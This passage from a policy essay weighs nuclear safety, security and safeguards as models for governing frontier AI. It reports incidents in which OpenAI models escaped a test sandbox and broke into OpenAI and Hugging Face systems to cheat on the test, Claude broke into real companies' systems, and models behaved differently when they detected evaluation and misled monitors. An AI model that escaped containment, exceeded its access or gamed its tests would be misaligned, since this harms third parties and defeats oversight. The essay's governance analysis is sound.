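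International law would do little to restrain the saboteurs if an AI treaty copied the nuclear Convention's exclusion of armed forces. A Chinese developer would also have good reason to distrust security software from a country that openly planned to sabotage it, and an American developer would likewise distrust software from China. Both could still use published designs and open code, because their own engineers could check them for hidden weaknesses.

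## Choosing among the three models for AI

Governments that distrust each other's software can still ask each other for evidence, but the evidence they need depends on what they fear. Most people who look for a nuclear model for AI think of the IAEA's safeguards inspectors or the regulators of power stations. Nuclear security gets much less attention, although it suits theft by criminals and disloyal staff better than the other two do. It works badly when the thief is another government. It is also designed for things that stay where their owner puts them, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's models did not stay where the company had put them.

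### The proposals

In the summer of 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set out a plan for regulating AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an "IAEA for AI", an American-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Access to the best models and to markets would depend on compliance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and the federal government oversees.

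The phrase "IAEA for AI" is vague because the real IAEA writes safety standards, advises on security when a state asks, and inspects under safeguards, with different powers in each role. Altman's version seems to borrow little from the IAEA's inspection role. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. All three plans rely on outsiders testing AI models before release, which is closer to safety regulation than to protecting material from theft.

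Academic work has a similar gap. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four groups: the early years of the technology, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The IAEA is prominent in the third group and reactor regulation in the fourth. Nuclear security has no group of its own and appears only in passing, for example in a study that used cybersecurity at nuclear facilities to help decide who should audit AI developers.

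*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. The most detailed comparison, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), also concerns safeguards. It looks for an AI version of each of 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses. A public database of company announcements, research papers and chip shipments looked highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. A compulsory list of all the hardware in each data centre looked much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand one.

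### Which objections apply to which model

Most critics of nuclear analogies for AI were thinking of safeguards or arms control, so their objections apply less to nuclear security.

Klyman and Piliero argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that nuclear technology has a hard line between civil and military use and that AI has none. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so it can promise to avoid both and let inspectors check. The line is less sharp than they suggest, since some research reactors use highly enriched uranium and France separates plutonium for its power stations. Still, nothing similar exists for language models, because the same model can write software for a bank and for an army. This is a serious problem for safeguards inspectors, who have to know which uses break the rules. Security inspectors can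 mostly ignore it, because stealing a model is theft regardless of how its owner used it.

Hatz lists other common objections. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. This difference matters little for the security model, because American power companies guard their own reactors under a public regulator. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and have had no shared shock like Hiroshima. The security model requires less agreement, since even a government that thinks the risks are exaggerated wouldn't want a gang to steal its best AI model. But the speed of AI progress and the ease of hiding software are problems for all three models.

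Rost also objects that an AI model may outwit its testers, whereas nuclear inspectors don't have to be as capable as the people they inspect. Recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them, with up to 80 per cent accuracy in one set of experiments, and may then behave differently. A security inspector mostly avoids this problem by testing the network and the staff instead of the model, but deciding how much protection the model needs still requires testing it.

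Two critics worry about the expectations the analogy creates. Wasil, writing for Lawfare, points to the difficulties the IAEA and international chemical weapons inspectors faced in Iran, Syria and Russia. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises hopes too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

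Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the nuclear policy would fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would probably react the same way to an AI agreement that protected American models and froze the American lead.

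### Four tests

Whether a nuclear model suits an AI risk depends on whether the parties want the same outcome, who the suspected wrongdoer is, what an outsider has to see, and whether anyone would notice a failure.

Nuclear safety works well when everyone wants to avoid the same accident and nobody is under suspicion. Outsiders then mainly need honest reports of faults. Large reactor accidents are also hard to hide. In 1986 a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. AI accidents may leave much fainter traces. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. The search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident from seven months earlier.

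Nuclear security suits a threat from a third party that none of the governments supports. Outsiders can learn a lot from test results without seeing the defences. The model is weakest for AI at detecting failure, because a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because if developers detected and disclosed one theft in five, there would be about an even chance that three thefts had all gone unreported.

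Safeguards are for cases in which the suspect is a government and the parties may want different outcomes. Outside inspectors then need independent measurements and a right of access, because the suspected government writes the reports. For AI, chips and data centres are the easiest things to measure, but counting chips doesn't reveal which model is running on them.

| Risk | Do the parties want the same outcome? | Who is the suspect? | What must an outsider see? | Would anyone notice a failure? | Closest model |
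|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by criminals | Yes | An outside gang | Results of mock attacks | Perhaps from logs, or when the gang uses the model | Security |
| Theft by a rival state | No, since one party may be the thief | A foreign intelligence service | Proof that the service isn't stealing, which nobody can give | Often not, because the thief stays quiet | Security at home, none between the two states |
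| A disloyal employee | Yes, unless a foreign state recruited the employee | Someone with authorised access | How many people can copy the weights, and how the developer checks them | Sometimes, from logs or colleagues | Security |
| An accident caused by a misaligned model | Mostly, though competition tempts developers to take risks | The model, or nobody | Test results, incident reports and records of training | If the damage is visible | Safety, with some measures from security |
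| A government secretly breaking an agreement | No | The government | Chips, data centres and what runs on them | Only through inspections, intelligence or whistleblowers | Safeguards |

A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by breaking rules to finish a task.

The rows overlap in practice. A foreign intelligence service may work through an employee, and investigators may identify the employee without finding the service. But the differences between the rows explain why people who want "a nuclear model for AI" so often disagree about which model to use. Someone who fears terrorists will see no need for foreign inspectors in server rooms, and a certificate of good cybersecurity is almost useless to someone who fears a secret military project.

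### The case for the security model

A security regime would require frontier developers to protect their model weights, which they already want to do because the weights are among their most valuable property. Such a rule therefore meets less resistance than a rule against training a profitable model. Better protection can also bring in business. Gekker and colleagues expect hardware that seals the weights to make AI usable in highly sensitive government settings where existing protection isn't good enough.

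Reviewers under this model judge competence. If they find a badly monitored server, they can recommend a repair without suggesting that the host government lied, which makes it easier for the government to invite them. Developers could also keep most of their secrets. No safeguards regime could allow that, because its inspectors have to rule out hidden activity by the owner.

The shared interest has limits, though. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company may suffer no consequences from a breach if the public never learns of it. Even a company that expected consequences would consider only its own losses. Suppose stronger protection costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the protection is worth only $100 million a year to the company, which will sensibly refuse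 to buy it. If the theft would also do $8 billion of harm to everyone else, the protection is worth $500 million a year to society. Developers therefore want security, but less of it than the public needs, and someone else has to require or fund the rest.

### The case against it

The security model works between governments only if they share an enemy, as they do when the threat comes from criminals. When the most capable thief is a foreign intelligence service, its government may be one of those taking part, and no reviewer of a developer's defences could certify that the service wasn't trying to steal the models.

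A well-guarded model can also still be misaligned. Perfect security would keep criminals from stealing its weights but would not change how it behaves for its owner or for millions of customers. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument against relying on security to keep a careful developer ahead while it works on this problem, as some people hope it will. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy, and Ord concludes that even that level of security would leave rival AI teams close behind, with little time for safety research.

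Developers could make some of the needed security improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and the supply of hardware would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Better security may also frighten other governments, because it gives the owner of a model more exclusive control over it. A government that expects a rival to use AI against it needs to know what the rival is doing with the model, which is a matter for safeguards.

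### Why safeguards need security first

Security might still make safeguards possible. If governments agree to limit what a model may do, inspectors have to monitor every running copy of it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as difficult. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and to monitor that centre closely.

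Suppose two countries agree not to use their best models for cyberattacks. Each country runs its models in only three listed data centres, where a monitoring system that both accept checks the models' work. If an employee sells a copy of the weights, the buyer can run it at a fourth site and use it to attack a power company, while the monitoring system correctly shows that all three listed sites are obeying the rules. Inspectors cannot search the world's computers for the copy, so the reliability of their evidence depends on how well the weights are protected.

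Scher and Thiergart describe a measure that could serve both purposes, which is to limit the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have very fast links to each other but only a slow link to anything outside. The slow link would carry questions and answers in text, but not the much larger flow of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together, so inspectors would know that the group was not helping with a large training run. The slow link would also delay a thief trying to copy a terabyte of weights.

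Inspectors could use a form of accounting to check compliance with a ban on large training runs. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that 6.9 million of these went to permitted work, 300,000 remain unexplained. A banned run that needs 5 million chip-hours can't fit into that gap. But it could fit into 17 months of similar gaps, or into one month's gaps at 17 data centres, because developers can increasingly spread training across several sites. Stolen weights would make the accounting less useful, since improving a finished model takes far fewer chip-hours than building one from scratch.

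Poor security would also give a cheating government an excuse. If foreign inspectors found a forbidden copy of a model's weights in a military laboratory, the government could claim that thieves had taken it and the army had recovered it. That claim would be much harder to believe if independent tests had shown that the weights were well protected.

This argument shows that some safeguards need security, but it doesn't show that security is enough. Ordinary security keeps out thieves but leaves the owner free to make copies. Under safeguards the owner is the suspect, so the protection has to hold against the government that controls the building, the guards and the power supply. A nuclear fuel plant's own lock and the IAEA's seal on the same door differ in the same way. A developer could satisfy every security test with a system that its government could easily switch off.

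Some safeguards don't depend on protecting weights, so inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres before anyone had solved that problem. Scher and Thiergart also note that very strong security, together with strict export controls on chips, might remove the need for an international agreement for a while, because the United States could then regulate frontier AI on its own. That looks much less realistic in late 2026, when models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

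Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research, although physical inspections could replace some of the missing technology. They list protecting model weights among the work that has to start early. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which combines legal bans on dangerous research with several kinds of verification. They think the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they see no political will for it. Security is therefore a sensible first investment, even for people who mainly want safeguards, because it protects against thieves whether or not a treaty follows.

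### Where security gets in the way of safety

Nuclear operators have long had to reconcile security with safety. INSAG-24, a 2010 report on the subject by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Group, warns that barriers meant to delay attackers can also delay staff who need to reach equipment in an emergency.

In the simplified reactor with two pumps, the operator has fortified one pump room. If the power fails, a technician might have ten minutes to open a valve there by hand. An electric lock that stays shut without power could cause a meltdown, but one that opens would let in any saboteur who cut the power first. The operator could keep a mechanical key under seal in the control room and put a battery-powered alarm on the door, so that the technician can get in at once and the guards know when someone enters.

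AI developers need to make a similar choice about who can shut a model down. If stopping a model takes the same two approvals as copying its weights, an engineer alone on a night shift can't stop one that is doing damage. It would be safer to require two approvals to copy the weights but let anyone on duty stop the model. A disloyal employee could then interrupt the service, but that would usually do less harm than a theft or an accident that nobody could halt.

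Secrecy causes harm more slowly. Researchers who study why a model misbehaves often need to look inside it, and strict security reduces the number of people who can. It also discourages developers from telling each other about faults, as nuclear operators do to learn from one another's accidents. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the politics of the early atomic age, which concluded that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

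Some of this conflict is avoidable, since many safety researchers don't need to export a model, and a developer can describe a fault after repairing it. But some research requires changing the weights freely, and a full account of how a model escaped its restrictions would help the next attacker. If security staff had the final word on all access, it would probably be harder to steal models but also harder to find their faults. Someone responsible for safety should be able to appeal their decisions.

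### When the model is the intruder

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards and put them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out, broke into parts of the company's own research systems, and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Around 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

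*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face treated a break-in as an ordinary crime and went to the police before it knew where the attack had come from. No person had ordered the break-in. A nuclear operator never has to consider whether the material it guards carried out an attack on its own, as an AI model can.

OpenAI was slow to connect its models to the attack. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the managers who handled a related problem in early July didn't understand their significance. The company made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company didn't monitor models under evaluation by default. It had monitored its everyday AI agents more carefully than the ones it had set to hacking.

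Several security measures would have helped. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically isolate critical systems from the internet. She called their idea of safety "so different from what big tech considers safe". OpenAI has since promised stronger isolation, less internet access and tighter control of model weights. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a mistake in the test's setup had left Claude connected to the internet, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them all.

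An AI model with authorised access and some knowledge of the systems around it resembles an insider. Limiting its access and recording its actions therefore make sense, but the other measures against insiders work less well.

Vetting depends on a record of past conduct, and Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. The threat of prison deters many human insiders but not a model. The two-person rule assumes two independent people, whereas OpenAI found that its agents adopted goals from one another. Using a separate AI model as the second person doesn't fully solve this. Some new monitors that Anthropic tried on the records of its incidents missed the most worrying one because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

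Nuclear safety better explains why the incidents happened. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and partly to tasks so difficult that its models had never solved them. Those are faults in design and procedure, which safety investigators look for. The test itself also added to the hazard, because measuring a dangerous ability meant running the model with fewer safeguards. Similarly, Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a safety test for which the operators had disabled some of its protection.

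Equipment in a nuclear plant may fail at the worst moment, but it doesn't search for a way around the barriers. Engineers can estimate how often two separate pumps will fail together, whereas a capable model may try every barrier until one gives way. For AI, the safety model therefore has to assume an intelligent opponent, as the security model does. The security model in turn has to adopt the idea of changing the opponent from safety, because a developer can retrain a model, which isn't possible with a gang. Anthropic takes much the same view, writing that "secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense".

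Safeguards would have contributed almost nothing, because no government had broken a promise and an inspector counting chips would have found them all in place. Inspectors who monitored what the chips were doing might have noticed the attack, but only if someone had told them to look for accidents as well as cheating.

None of the three nuclear models by itself covers an AI intruder. The safety model comes closest, provided that developers also isolate and monitor their AI systems as they would opponents. Its regulator would need the powers of a reactor regulator, including the right to investigate. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its models' behaviour, but Jackson and Ford consider the limits of that investigation even more alarming than its findings. By contrast, American nuclear operators can't choose how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sees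 after an accident.

Other companies and countries would also need a warning. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross its borders. Nothing similar exists for AI, and Booth reports that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose what its models had done.

Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim, asked an AI model for help with its defence, but the model's safeguards against hacking got in the way, so the company turned to an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Like the lock on the pump room, the safeguards kept out the people trying to stop the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI. His company's business depends on open models, but the difficulty was real. Developers could arrange emergency access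 in advance for defenders whose identity they have checked.

In the first hours of an attack like this, the victim can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign agency or another company's escaped model. Separate hotlines for crime, espionage and AI accidents would force the victim to guess. A single reporting office could take the call, ask every frontier developer to check its own systems, and determine later which of the three it was.
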